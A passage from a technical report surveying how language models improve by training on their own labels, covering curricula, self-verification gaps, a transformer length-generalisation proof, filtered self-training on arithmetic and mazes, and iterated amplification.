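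The condition on $\gamma$ also rules out large gaps in coverage. The model that drops carries never solves about 25% of three-digit sums, so $\gamma$ is at least 0.25 and the floor cannot exceed 75%.

In the experiments, progress was slower than in the worked example, but it depended on difficulty and data in the way the theory suggests. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Qwen2.5-3B went from 10.4% to 13.6% in three rounds. The larger Qwen3-8B started at 27.5%. With 600 questions a round it fell to 23.5%, but with 2,400 it rose to 30.7%. Sampling 16 answers to each question instead of one brought it to 32.9%, because a question yields training data if any of its answers passes. A model that started too high also lost accuracy, slipping from 97.9% to 96.7% on easy exercises from another mathematics set. When a small Llama model had to give the length of the shortest path between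 two points in a graph, accuracy declined on the easiest sets of tasks and became unstable or collapsed on the hardest.

### Easy first or all levels at once

The same theory compares an easy-to-hard schedule with an even mixture of all levels in every round. Starting with easy questions has the advantage that more answers pass in the first round, so the second model trains on more data. The cost comes at each step up, when the pass rate drops again. The easy-to-hard schedule has the higher guarantee if three conditions hold:

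- Each round has enough questions. Below a critical number, the advantage disappears abruptly.
- The model's starting accuracy is above a threshold, which falls as the number of questions grows.
- Neighbouring levels differ moderately and predictably in difficulty. If they hardly differ, the order doesn't matter, and if they differ too much, too few answers pass after each step.

This compares two floors, and the schedule with the higher floor may not produce the better model. The experiments give the comparison some support, though. On the graph task, the easy-to-hard schedule began to do better at roughly 2,000 to 3,000 questions a round for most starting accuracies between 35% and 55%. Its lead was usually largest when the model was about 15% to 40% more likely to solve a question at the first level than at the second.

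Qwen3-8B trained for three rounds on ten types of mathematics exercise, with schedules that ranged from an even mixture of easy, medium and hard problems to a strict sequence of the three. The best schedule lay between these extremes for nine of the ten types. For long additions and subtractions, a mostly ordered schedule beat the mixture by 17 percentage points, compared with 11 for the strict sequence. The strict sequence did worse than the mixture on four types, by as much as 6.6 points for finding the nearest whole-number root. The researchers left out types where the schedule made little difference, so these ten are a favourable selection.

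### What a model can gain by checking itself

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that when a model is its own checker, training on its outputs can save computation even though it adds no information. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that a model cannot create information by processing its own outputs, so it seems to have nothing to learn from them. But a model can contain a good answer that it rarely produces, and training on that answer saves the work of finding it again, as training on the results of a chess search does.

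In sharpening, a model scores its own answers, and training shifts its probability towards the answers with the highest scores. The simplest score is the probability the model assigns to the whole answer. This is easy to calculate for a given answer, but finding the most probable answer can be very hard. Suppose a model begins an answer with A 60% of the time and then continues in one of two equally likely ways. The other 40% of the time, it begins with B and always continues in the same way. Picking the likeliest word at each step produces an answer that starts with A and has a probability of 30%, while the answer that starts with B has a probability of 40%. Sampling many complete answers and keeping the most probable one would find the answer that starts with B.

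Sharpening helps if the most probable answer tends to be correct. If a model gives the correct answer to a question 30% of the time and no wrong answer more than 10% of the time, sharpening raises its accuracy on that question from 30% to 100%. If one wrong answer has a probability of 40%, sharpening lowers the accuracy to zero. Training on majority answers carries the same risk. Huang and colleagues tried seven models on six tasks, and choosing the most probable of 50 samples often beat choosing an answer word by word. Choosing the most probable candidate failed for the eigenvalue model of Feng and colleagues. For 60% of matrices, at least one of that model's 50 leading candidates was within 1% of the truth, but the most probable one was that close for only 19%, slightly fewer than without the search for extra candidates.

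The number of samples needed depends on how probable the best answer is initially. Huang and colleagues define a coverage coefficient, the average over questions of $1/\pi(y^*)$, where $\pi(y^*)$ is the probability of the model's most likely answer. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples and scores answers needs a number of samples at least proportional to this coefficient, and that training on the best of many samples comes close to this minimum. If each step of the best answer has a probability of 90%, the coefficient is about 190 for 50 steps and 1.4 billion for 200. Methods that deliberately explore unusual answers can sometimes need fewer samples.

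The objection also has less force when information enters from outside the model. An independent checker adds information with every verdict, which is why the loop of Yi and colleagues moves towards the checker's estimate. New questions can also add information. Feng and colleagues attribute the gains from Llama-2's own selection to summaries of articles that were not in its original training data.

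### Why self-checking runs out

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure the benefit of a check by the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy of the answers after filtering minus the accuracy before. For a single question, the purity formula gives

$$\text{gap} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(t-f)}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}.$$

The gap is positive only if the check is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one, and it is zero if the model always or never gets the question right.

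Song and colleagues measured the gap for several families of language models from 2023 and 2024, using 128 answers to each question. With nearly every checking method, the smallest models had no positive gap on mathematics, although they solved some of the problems. With a stable checking method, the gap as a share of the remaining errors grew with the computing power used in pretraining. For factual questions it stayed below one percentage point at every model size, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either. Small Sudoku puzzles are easy to check in principle, but only the largest models improved on them. Filtering raised the accuracy of one 72-billion-parameter model from 9% to 26%, while its 7-billion-parameter relative stayed at 2%. When the checker stayed the same but a stronger model wrote the answers, the gap shrank because the stronger model's mistakes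 were harder to spot.

Repeating the process on GSM8K brought the gap close to zero within two or three rounds for models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. A model that trains on the answers it accepts gradually stops producing answers it would reject. Its remaining answers pass the check whether they are right or wrong, so $t$ and $f$ become almost equal. Coverage also shrank. After several rounds, the model was more likely to find a correct answer within a few attempts but less likely to find one within many. Song and colleagues suspect that it failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones. This is a particular concern for a loop that moves to harder problems, where correct answers are already rare.

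Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the slowdown with two equations. Let $U_s$ be the model's uncertainty about its direct answers and $U_v$ its uncertainty about the answers it selects after checking. Both fall at rates that depend on the gap $G = U_s - U_v$:

$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha\,(kG - b), \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta\,(kG - b), \qquad \alpha > \beta,$$

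where $t$ is now training time and the other letters are constants. Direct answers improve faster than checked ones, so the gap narrows and progress slows exponentially. If $U_s$ starts at 1.0 and $U_v$ at 0.7, with $\alpha$ three times $\beta$ and $b = 0$, both end at 0.55. If the checked answers did not improve at all, both would end at 0.7.

The equations describe the measured uncertainty but are not derived from how neural networks learn. They fit it well over ten passes through the data, but so would many other curves that level off. Lower uncertainty also doesn't always mean fewer errors, since a model can become more certain of a wrong answer. Accuracy did rise in these runs. For example, the small model Phi-4-mini improved from 30% to 45% on the competition mathematics questions it trained on. Adding answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, raised final accuracy on these problems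 by another one to three points, and adding them early or late made little difference.

A better checker can raise the plateau. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) trained the checker along with the model and reports a 30% improvement beyond the point where ordinary reinforcement learning levelled off. The rewards still came from verifiable answers, so the gain did not come from self-checking alone.

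The runs by Song and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues used a fixed set of problems. Harder problems bring new mistakes, and the model may be able to catch some of them, so the gap can reopen at each new level, but only if $t$ exceeds $f$ there too. According to *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, the advantage of checking over answering is not universal and varies with the difficulty of the problem and the abilities of the model and its checker.

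## A proof that a transformer can double its problem length each round

The results so far describe a model's error rates but not how it computes its answers. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, follow the weights of a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, through training. They prove that on one family of problems the model can repeatedly label problems twice as long as the ones it last trained on and train on those labels, without any filtering. Experiments by Lee and colleagues prompted the work.

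### Tracking a ball under five cups

The task is to track a state through a sequence of actions. For example, a ball is under one of five cups in a row, each action rearranges the cups, and the model must work out where the ball ends up. The difficulty level is the number of actions, $L$.

In the paper's format, the state after each action has its own name. A two-step problem might be $b = P(a)$, $c = Q(b)$, $a = 2$. The ball starts in position 2, and rearrangement $P$ moves it first, then $Q$. The model writes the ball's position after each action, perhaps $b = 4$ and then $c = 1$.

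There are 120 ways to rearrange five cups, and 24 of them take a ball from position 2 to position 4. If a dial has six positions and each action turns it by a fixed number of steps, only one of the six possible turns takes it from 2 to 4. The dial's actions are simply transitive, which means that for any two states, exactly one action takes the first to the second. These actions form the group $C_6$, and the rearrangements of five cups form $S_5$.

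The model needs written steps to track the cups because writing down each state turns one long computation into many short ones. Complexity theorists widely believe that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot track such rearrangements over arbitrarily long sequences in a single pass. In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), a two-layer transformer that had to give the final arrangement directly could handle only six rearrangements. At twelve or more, it did no better than chance, even with eight times the training budget.

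### Why attention stays unfocused

To write $c$ in the example, the model needs the clause $c = Q(b)$, which gives the action, and the clause $b = 4$, which gives the current state. Attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much weight each piece of the input gets, must pick out these two clauses. Both contain the name $b$, so attention can learn to select clauses that contain the current name. Another part of the transformer, the feed-forward network, then applies the action to the state.

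Some attention always goes to other clauses, and training reduces it only as long as it makes the answers worse. Suppose the ball is in position 2 and the correct action swaps cups 2 and 4. Another clause moves every cup two places to the right, wrapping round at the end. That also takes the ball to position 4, so attention to the wrong clause still gives the right answer. If the ball were in position 1, the swap would leave it there but the shift would move it to 3. Huang, Wen and colleagues call such clauses distractors. Because of them, the model's answers can become almost perfect, leaving training almost nothing to correct, while a fixed share of its attention is still on the wrong clauses.

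The number of distractors can't be the whole explanation, because they are nearly as common for dials, where the paper treats them as negligible. A random clause repeats the required turn of a six-position dial with probability 1/6, while a random rearrangement of five cups sends the ball to the right place with probability 1/5. The proof suggests that what the feed-forward network learns also matters. For a dial, the action and the current state contribute equally to the right answer, but with $n$ cups the action contributes about $n$ times as much, which makes it harder to keep attention balanced between the two clauses.

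In longer problems, more attention goes to irrelevant clauses because there are more of them. Suppose that at the last step of a five-action problem, 1% of attention is split equally among the eight irrelevant clauses. If nothing else changes, the irrelevant clauses' total share rises to 2.2% with ten actions, 9% with forty and 29% with 160. If the share starts at 0.01%, it reaches only 0.4% with 160 actions.

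For dials, the proof shows that training on one-step and two-step problems reduces the misdirected share to about $d^{-c}$. Here $d$ is the size of the vocabulary, which counts all names, actions and states, and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The model then solves problems of up to roughly $d^{c}$ steps without further training. For cups, the share is still above a fixed constant when training stops, so the model can handle only a constant multiple of the length it trained on. Huang, Wen and colleagues prove that it can handle twice that length. The mechanism and experiments suggest that it can't go much further, but the paper doesn't prove this.

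### The doubling theorem

The seed model $M_1$ trains on correct labels for problems of one and two steps. In each later stage, $M_{k-1}$ labels problems of length $2^k$, always choosing its most probable answer, and training on those labels gives $M_k$. The theorem states that

$$\text{error of } M_k \text{ at length } 2^{k+1} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\text{poly}(d)},$$

which means that the error shrinks at least as fast as some fixed power of $1/d$ when the vocabulary grows.

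No name may occur twice in a chain, so the number of names limits how long a chain can be. Since most of the vocabulary consists of names, the longest chain is roughly proportional to $d$, and about $\log d$ stages are enough to reach it. With 1,000 names, for instance, the longest chain has 999 steps. The seed model trains on chains of up to 2 steps, and eight doublings raise that limit to 512. After training at that length, the model can handle the remaining lengths up to 999.

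The error in the theorem is the average chance of a mistake at a single step when all earlier steps are correct. These chances add up over a chain, so if each step fails with probability $d^{-3}$, a chain of $d$ steps fails with probability at most $d^{-2}$.

Dilution depends on the ratio between successive lengths, so a step from 100 to 200 is no harder than one from 10 to 20. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) find in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* that the ratio also matters when a model trains on all lengths at once and is rewarded for correct final answers. If each length is at most a constant multiple of the one before, progress on shorter problems makes the next ones learnable in time. With large gaps, learning stalls for long periods before it jumps. The same happened when they trained a language model to multiply numbers of different lengths. However,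 those rewards come from an exact check of the answer, which self-labelling lacks.

### Why errors do not accumulate

The labels are correct in every stage, so there are no errors to pass on. When the length doubles, the misdirected share of attention at most doubles for the answer on which the proof trains, and at most quadruples for the last answers in the chain. If the share was small enough before, the correct answer still has a clear lead. The lead is a constant times $\log d$, and the model's probabilities depend exponentially on it, so a lead of $2\log d$ makes the correct answer $d^2$ times as likely as a rival. The labelling model always picks the most probable answer, so the small remaining probability of a mistake doesn't affect the labels. In this report's notation, $\rho_r$ is zero even without a filter.

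Doubling the problem length doubles the misdirected share of attention, but training at the new length reduces it again before it can change a label. The worst-case bounds for drifting data, by contrast, allow the label error to grow exponentially. To keep the misdirected share constant while the number of irrelevant clauses doubles, the attention score of the two relevant clauses only has to rise by $\log 2$, or about 0.7. Over all the stages, these increases add up to about $\log d$, the same order of magnitude that a dial model reaches in a single training run.

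The second reason is that self-made labels never change what the feed-forward network has learned about the effect of each action. It learns this from correct one-step problems, in which only the two relevant clauses are present, and its weights are then frozen. With five cups there are 600 combinations of action and position, and one-step problems cover them all, so longer problems contain no new kind of step. The two-digit sums in the earlier addition example, by contrast, left out part of the rule.

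Freezing would also preserve a wrong rule. If the seed model had learned one of the 600 combinations wrongly, about 23% of random 160-step chains would include that combination. Later steps would not repair the mistake, because no rearrangement moves two balls from different positions into the same one.

In the proof, each stage also trains the model on only the second answer in the chain, in a problem that contains all $2^k$ action clauses. The model is therefore trained to find the right clause among many, but each label is only two steps deep, so mistakes that build up over a long chain cannot enter the training data.

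### The experiments on dials and cups

Huang, Wen and colleagues tested both tasks on a one-layer transformer with two attention heads. The model had to generate every intermediate state itself, and a problem counted as solved only if every state was correct. This is stricter than the theorem's measure.

After training on correct five-step problems, the dial model was nearly perfect at lengths up to 160 steps, while the cup model generalized only to a modest multiple of its training length. The cup model then labelled ten-step problems and trained on them, and repeated this with 20 and 40 steps. After the last round, it was also nearly perfect up to 160 steps, which is four times the length of its last training problems and 32 times the length of the last problems with trusted labels.

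The doubling guarantee is therefore conservative, at least in these experiments. The experiments also used the complete chains the model wrote, so they test a more realistic loop than the proof covers. But the tasks have simple, fixed rules, and no experiment tested deliberately corrupted labels.

Measurements of attention only partly support the proposed mechanism. When the researchers shuffled the action clauses, attention still followed the names, as the theory predicts. As problems grew from five steps to ten and twenty, attention to the correct action clause fell in the cup model, especially late in the chain, but held steady in the dial model. Attention to the clause with the current state showed the opposite pattern, dropping sharply in the dial model with no visible loss of accuracy. Huang, Wen and colleagues conjecture that finding the action limits the length of problems the models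 can solve.

### What the proof assumes

The guarantee depends on a simplified setting:

- The transformer has one layer and no information about the order of clauses. Training can change only two of the 25 blocks in its attention matrix, the two that compare the current name with names in other clauses, so the model cannot learn many of the bad habits open to a full-sized one.
- Every step has a fixed format, and the seed problems come with correct intermediate states as well as correct final answers.
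- Training uses the average over all possible problems, which amounts to unlimited data.
- The result holds for sufficiently large vocabularies, and the number of cups may grow only extremely slowly with $d$. If the hidden constant in that condition were 1, five cups would call for a vocabulary size with more than 100,000 digits. The theorem describes a trend, and the experiments are the only evidence at practical sizes.

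The proof also relies heavily on the step names. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, show that with a fixed set of symbols and standard ways of marking position, written reasoning is not expected to carry over to much longer problems on tasks as hard as tracking the cups. They point out that the proof of Huang, Wen and colleagues avoids this barrier because the supply of step names grows with the problem. Kraus and colleagues also trained a six-layer transformer on sequences of up to 30 rearrangements. Adding unique markers to the steps let it generalise to about 1.7 times that length, and also recording how each value changed improved generalisation further. Much of the success may therefore depend on a format that marks exactly where the model should look, and few real problems come in that format.

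The proof does not cover noisy labels. Its central step is that training on the model's own labels has exactly the same effect as training on correct ones, which is true only because the two sets of labels are identical. If even a small share were wrong, the proof would need a new step showing that attention still sharpens enough for the next doubling. If misdirected attention caused the wrong labels, training on them could reinforce it, and the next model would start the longer problems with attention favoring the correct positions by a smaller margin. Letting the feed-forward network keep learning would add a second risk, since wrong labels could then alter the rule itself. The theorem gives no error rate below which either effect stays harmless.

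## Experiments with arithmetic, strings and mazes

Ordinary transformers usually produce some wrong labels, so researchers need experiments to find out whether self-training still works despite them. Arithmetic, string and maze problems suit these experiments because a short program can generate any number of them at any difficulty level and compute the correct answers. The model trains on those answers only in the seed data, but researchers can use them to measure the error rate of the model's own labels.

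### Adding longer numbers with written reasoning

In 2023, Zhang and Parkes published an early success, SECToR (Self-Education via Chain-of-Thought Reasoning). They wrote that earlier attempts with language models had stalled after a few rounds at most. They started from a 582-million-parameter version of ByT5, a pretrained language model that reads text byte by byte. At first it got only about 4% of one-digit sums right.

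The seed data were correctly labelled sums of up to 6 digits. The model learned from them both to answer directly and to shorten a sum by one digit. Shortening worked almost perfectly on sums one digit longer than the training data, but direct answering did not. The loop uses shortening to make training examples for direct answering.

Suppose the model has to solve 4831567 + 2945876, where each number has one more digit than those in the labelled sums. The last digits add to 13, so the answer ends in 3 and 483156 + 294587 + 1 remains. The model answers that six-digit problem directly with 777744, so its first guess for the whole sum is 7777443. Removing another digit leaves 48315 + 29458 + 1, which gives a second guess. By the fifth guess, only 48 + 29 remains. A vote among the five guesses then decides the answer.

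A mistake in a direct answer spoils only one of the five guesses, while a mistake in the first shortening spoils all five. If each direct answer is right 75% of the time and the mistakes are independent, at least three of the five guesses are right 90% of the time. Zhang and Parkes therefore required the model to get 75% of the direct answers and 100% of the shortenings right, on test sets of 128 problems each, before moving up a digit.

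The model then has to reach the same answer with the numbers swapped, as 2945876 + 4831567. Direct answers to sums one digit longer had extremely high error rates. Shortening alone lowered them, the five guesses lowered them further, and the swap check removed some of the remaining errors. For the 582-million-parameter model, though, shortening plus the swap check worked about as well as five guesses plus the swap check. Zhang and Parkes suspect that errors in plain shortening are less likely to recur when the numbers are swapped, which would make the swap check more effective.

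The model completed 22 rounds, from 7 to 28 digits. It then gave direct answers with 98–100% accuracy on sums of up to 29 digits, 88% at 30 digits and 52% at 32. From 35 digits on, it got none right. The run ended because training on 29-digit sums failed to bring the model up to the required standard. Zhang and Parkes attribute this to accumulated errors and suggest that a larger model or a stricter check might have extended the run. A smaller model with 300 million parameters went from 8 labelled digits to 24, and a second run with the larger model went from 5 to 21. The stopping point varied between runs, so 29 digits is not a fixed limit of the method.

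All the training data after the first phase came from the model. The tests for moving to problems with one more digit probably did use correct answers, since Zhang and Parkes describe scoring against reference solutions. If so, correct answers helped set the schedule, though not the labels.

### Smaller models without an improvement step

Lee and colleagues left out the extra work when labelling problems. Their main models have 14 million parameters, about a fortieth the size of the larger ByT5 model, and learn each task from scratch. In most of their experiments, each round adds 50,000 problems that are one step harder, and the model labels them with its most probable answer. A test answer counts as correct only if every character is right.

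| Task | Seed data | Result without a filter | Result with a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, digits reversed | Up to 16 digits | Near-perfect up to 100 digits | Not needed |
| Copying or reversing a string | Up to 10 symbols | Over 120 symbols | Not needed |
| Ordinary addition | Up to 10 digits | Collapse within ten rounds | About 75 digits |
| Multiplication | Up to 5-by-5 digits | 13.7% correct at 6-by-6 | Near-perfect up to 9-by-9 |
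| Mazes with longer paths | Up to 9 moves | Collapse | About 30 moves |
| Mazes with more nodes | Up to 30 nodes | Gradual decline | Labels over 99.7% correct |

(Lee and colleagues give 10 digits as the starting point for the 100-digit result in their abstract, but the experiment with reversed digits started from 16.)

The first two tasks need no filter because each step of the answer depends on little information. In reversed addition, the model writes the units first, and each later digit depends only on two digits and a carry. In ordinary addition, it must write the first digit before working out any carries. For example, 44444 + 55555 is 99999, but 44445 + 55555 is 100000, so adding 1 to the first number changes every digit of the answer.

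Long chains of carries are rare in random sums, so a model could score well without handling them. Lee and colleagues therefore built a test set with at least 500 sums for each chain length. After ten rounds of training on sums of up to 19 digits, the reversed-addition model was almost perfect on chains of every length. The ordinary-addition model's accuracy fell to 80% when a carry ran through all 20 digits. Both models had therefore learned to handle chains much longer than the short ones that dominate their training data. Their seed data contained carries through several columns, unlike the two-digit sums in the earlier example of the dropped carry.

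### Why a length filter works

Wrong answers to problems beyond the training range are often too short. In reversed addition, short answers make up a growing share of the errors as the rounds go on. In multiplication, the model writes out its intermediate steps but often skips some of them.

A label's length can reveal some errors even when the correct answer is unknown. For ordinary addition, Lee and colleagues discarded every label more than two digits shorter than the longest one in its batch. The sum of two 11-digit numbers has 11 or 12 digits, so if the longest label has 12, the filter removes any with fewer than 10. It can miss a single dropped digit, and it never catches a wrong digit in an answer of normal length.

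Even this rough check prevented the collapse. After 60 rounds, accuracy was above 98% for sums of up to 70 digits. Short labels are probably especially harmful because they train the model to stop early, which it would then also do at the next level. The filter also depends on the fact that addition problems of the same size have answers of almost the same length.

### A similar run that stopped at nine digits

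Shin and colleagues tested whether the same method worked in their own set-up. They trained models of almost the same size on ordinary sums of 3 to 7 digits and made sure the models were also accurate at 8 digits. They then used Lee and colleagues' length filter and added one digit per round. The models could solve 9-digit sums after the first round, but they still couldn't solve longer ones after 16 rounds. From 10 digits on, most of their labels were wrong but had a plausible length, so the filter kept them.

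Shin and colleagues' replication differed from Lee and colleagues' original experiment in several ways. Its seed data had 250,000 sums of up to 7 digits, while the original had 2 million of up to 10 digits. The first training phase also used smaller batches, so the models trained on about a quarter as many examples. In later rounds, both experiments mixed in short sums to preserve old skills, but Shin and colleagues had the current model relabel them, while Lee and colleagues kept the correct labels. No experiment separates the effects of these differences.

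Shin and colleagues argue that direct self-labelling can extend only as far as the model already generalises. Results from two of their other tasks support this. In one, a model trained on single rooms had to find a route through a chain of rooms. Its accuracy on two or more rooms was zero both at the start and after 12 rounds. In the other, the model had to find the longest run of equal symbols in a string. The seed model already got 59.8% of the longer strings right, and self-labelling without a filter raised this to 75.9%.

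The seed model's accuracy one step beyond the labelled data may therefore matter more than the number of rounds. Zhang and Parkes's model also generalised poorly when it answered directly, and they overcame this by having it write out its reasoning. Lee and colleagues did not need written reasoning for addition because their seed models were already accurate enough one step beyond the labelled data.

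### Agreement between separately trained models

Multiplication is an example of a task where that margin is small. The seed data were 5 million products of numbers with up to 5 digits, each with the intermediate steps written out. Going straight from 5-by-5 to 6-by-6 products gave poor results, so Lee and colleagues lengthened one number at a time, through 6-by-1, 6-by-2 and so on. Even so, accuracy at 6-by-6 was only 13.7% after seven rounds without a filter.

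Models trained on the same problems from different random starting points failed in different ways. Lee and colleagues therefore trained five models in parallel and kept a label only if at least four produced the same output. On 5-by-6 products, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the labels that passed the vote were correct. By the purity formula, a correct label was about 30 times as likely to pass as a wrong one.

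The filter is effective because a long calculation can go wrong in many ways, while this format allows only one correct solution. A wrong label passes only if four models make the same mistake in the same place. However, few labels survive when accuracy is low. If five models were each right 31% of the time and their successes were independent, four or more would agree on the correct answer for only about 3.5% of problems. Real models tend to succeed on the same problems, so the actual share was probably higher.

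Even with voting, most of the wrong answers were too short, which suggests that several models left out the same steps. The length filter catches some of these answers. After seven rounds, voting alone beat the length filter alone, and the two together brought 6-by-6 products close to perfect accuracy. By round 31, the combination had reached 9-by-9 products.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came from the vote or just from the extra data that five models produce. A single model trained on five times as many self-made labels, with no vote, did worse than one trained on the usual number. The extra unfiltered data added more examples of the same faults. Five models that trained on one shared set of self-made labels also generalised less well than five that each made their own. Whether the models had started from the same labelled seed data mattered little. The differences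 between models that make voting useful can therefore arise by chance during training, and they last longer if the models don't share their labels.

### Voting compared with a path checker

The mazes have no loops, so only one shortest path connects any two nodes. The problem lists each node's neighbours, and the model writes the path as a sequence of nodes. In the main experiment, the mazes had 30 nodes and the seed data contained paths of up to 9 moves. Each round added one move. Without a filter, the labels got steadily worse until self-training collapsed. When Lee and colleagues kept only the paths on which three models agreed, self-training continued to about 30 moves, roughly the longest path that fits in such a maze.

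They then replaced the vote with a program that checked whether each move followed a real connection and whether the path ended at the goal. The program was slightly weaker than an exact verifier because it didn't test for repeated nodes, so it would accept a path that enters a dead end and comes back. Checking only the moves worked much better than checking only the end, probably because the goal appears in the question and a model can write it at the end of an impossible route.

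Voting performed about as well as the checker, which is encouraging for problems that have no checker. But if all three models shared a systematic error, the vote would accept it, whereas the path checker would still reject any impossible move. Voting also requires training three models instead of one.

### How large each step can be

A step up in difficulty is safe if the current model labels most of the new problems correctly. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the safe step grew over successive rounds. They added one digit or symbol to the training problems each round and counted how many further lengths each model could handle with over 99% accuracy. For copying and reversed addition, that number rose roughly linearly with the number of rounds.

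If the margin grows in proportion to the length already reached, a loop that uses the full margin each round can increase the length exponentially. If a model could always handle numbers 10% longer than those it trained on, going from 20 to 100 digits would take about 17 rounds, compared with 80 at one digit per round. Huang and colleagues based the design of their cup-tracking experiment on this loop and doubled the length each round.

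Lee and colleagues tried an accelerated schedule in which each round drew new problems from every length on which the model already scored above 99%. This let the model reach long strings and sums in far fewer rounds. With a similar schedule for multiplication, which used more pairs of lengths in each later round, the model achieved perfect test results at 10-by-10 digits after 19 rounds, compared with the 41 that the standard schedule would need.

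However, they chose the lengths for copying and addition using accuracy on test problems with known answers, which they acknowledge would not be available in a real application. The experiment shows that a fast schedule exists but not how to find one without correct answers. A practical version would need a substitute for accuracy, perhaps the rate at which separately trained models agree.

Steps can also be too small to be useful, as *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* predicts for a loop with exact checks on the answers. Without those checks, steps that are too small waste computation, but steps that are too large fill the training data with wrong labels, so it is safer to err towards small steps in the early rounds, when the margin is narrow.

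### Pretrained models

Lee and colleagues repeated the reversed-addition experiment with two pretrained Llama models, of about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They fed the models numbers one character at a time and trained only a small set of added weights. The larger model generalised further beyond its training lengths than the smaller one. With the accelerated schedule, both reached long sums in fewer rounds than the 14-million-parameter model trained from scratch.

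The comparison doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from that of size, since the pretrained models are also at least 70 times as large. Zhang and Parkes offer some evidence on size alone, because both of their models were pretrained. The model with 582 million parameters was ready to label its own data after about half a million training examples with up to 6 digits. The model with 300 million parameters needed almost 4 million examples with up to 8 digits. They conjecture that a sufficiently large model could skip the initial training on labelled data. But even a ByT5 model with 3.7 billion parameters could barely add one-digit numbers before it was trained on sums.

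### What a problem generator makes easy

In all these experiments, difficulty is a number that the researchers control. They can ask for sums with exactly one more digit and know that the rule for solving them stays the same. Ordinary questions have no such scale, so a set meant to be slightly harder may include some problems far beyond the model, and the model will label those too. Lee and colleagues say that defining difficulty for real tasks is an open problem.

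They also point out that their models produce only the answers, while a program supplies the problems. Strict filters are practical when the supply of problems is unlimited. If a vote keeps one label in ten, the program can generate ten times as many problems. The same filter would reduce a fixed collection of 10,000 questions to 1,000, and those left would probably be the easiest.

When a program supplies correct answers as well as problems, a model can instead train on the problems it gets wrong. In *Teaching by Failure*, Vejendla (2025) trained a transformer on 10,000 labelled sums of up to 3 digits, then repeatedly tested it on longer ones. After each test, the model trained further on the sums it had got wrong, with correct answers from a calculator. The area under the curve of accuracy against length, for lengths beyond the original data, was 0.61 with this method, 0.15 with an ordinary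 short-to-long schedule and 0.02 with no further training. Mistakes with a single carry fell from 65% of the failures in the first round to 5% in the fourth.

A self-labelling loop can't use this strategy because it has no correct labels for the problems the model fails on. The model must first learn to solve them by training on other problems, and sometimes that never happens. When Lee and colleagues trained models to multiply without written steps, the models generalised too poorly beyond their seed data for self-labelling to begin.

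## Building labels for hard problems from answers to easier parts

Direct self-labelling stops working when problems become too hard for the model to generalise to. Building labels by combining the answers to easier parts gets around that limit, but the labels can still contain errors, either from those answers or from the way they are combined.

### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, a way to build labels for tasks that are too complex for people to demonstrate or judge. A human expert splits a question into subquestions, the model answers each one, and the expert combines the answers. The model then learns to predict the combined answer from the question alone, which makes it more useful for harder questions. With no outside score, what counts as a good answer depends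 entirely on how the expert splits questions and combines answers. A second model learns to imitate the expert, so the expert doesn't have to help build every label. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network, which a person could split into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact.

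The experiments used much simpler problems, with a hand-written program in place of the expert. In one task, the model received a rearrangement of up to 64 items and had to predict where an item would end up after as many as 63 repetitions. To find the answer for ten repetitions, the program queried the model for where five repetitions would take the item, then for where five more would take it from there. Only answers for a single repetition were guaranteed to be correct. Another task was to find the distance between two points in a network.

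The models learned all five tasks almost as quickly as models trained on correct answers. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of labelled examples, while amplification took 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the splitting program and about twice as much computation per question. The problems grew whenever the model could reproduce at least 85% of its own training labels, so the schedule needed no correct answers either. A model could pass that test by learning wrong labels, although the program flagged subanswers that contradicted each other.

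### The dispute over accumulating errors

In the repetition task, each level of splitting lost a little accuracy in two places. A combined answer needs several correct subanswers, so the combined answers were slightly less accurate than the model's own answers one level down. The model was in turn less accurate than the combined answers it imitated. If imitation adds an error $b$ at each level $d$, then

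$$e_{d+1} \le 2e_d + b,$$

which is the earlier recursion with $a = 2$. The fifth level covers 32 to 63 repetitions, and the error there can reach $31b$. That is 3.1% if $b$ is 0.1%, but 31% if $b$ is 1%. The bound roughly doubles at each level, but so does the number of repetitions, so the error grows only in proportion to the size of the problem.

People disputed from the start whether this would hold for realistic tasks. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. His list of possible reasons included errors that amplification makes larger and that are hard to control. One prizewinner, who posts as eric_langlois, argued that the method would make the system modestly more capable, and that an error in its goals would grow as its ability did.

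Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, were more concerned about the training step. A model could work out 384 × 19 by splitting it into simpler products, but a small network can't learn to multiply large numbers in a single step, even from correct answers. Learning from its own answers is generally harder. They suggest letting the model use the slower splitting method where its direct answers are unreliable.

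One way to reduce errors is to ask several copies of the model about each part and take the majority answer. If ten parts each fail independently 1% of the time, almost 10% of the combined answers are wrong. With three independent copies answering each part, this falls to about 0.3%. Taking the majority doesn't help when most copies make the same mistake.

### Joining rooms, sums and strings

Shin and colleagues measured how much error came from answering the parts of a problem and how much came from combining those answers. In each round, they paired each harder problem with a ready-made plan for splitting it into parts. The current model answered the parts in order, and later parts could depend on earlier answers. A rule then combined the answers into a label, and filtering and training followed as usual. The method used no known correct answers to the harder problems.

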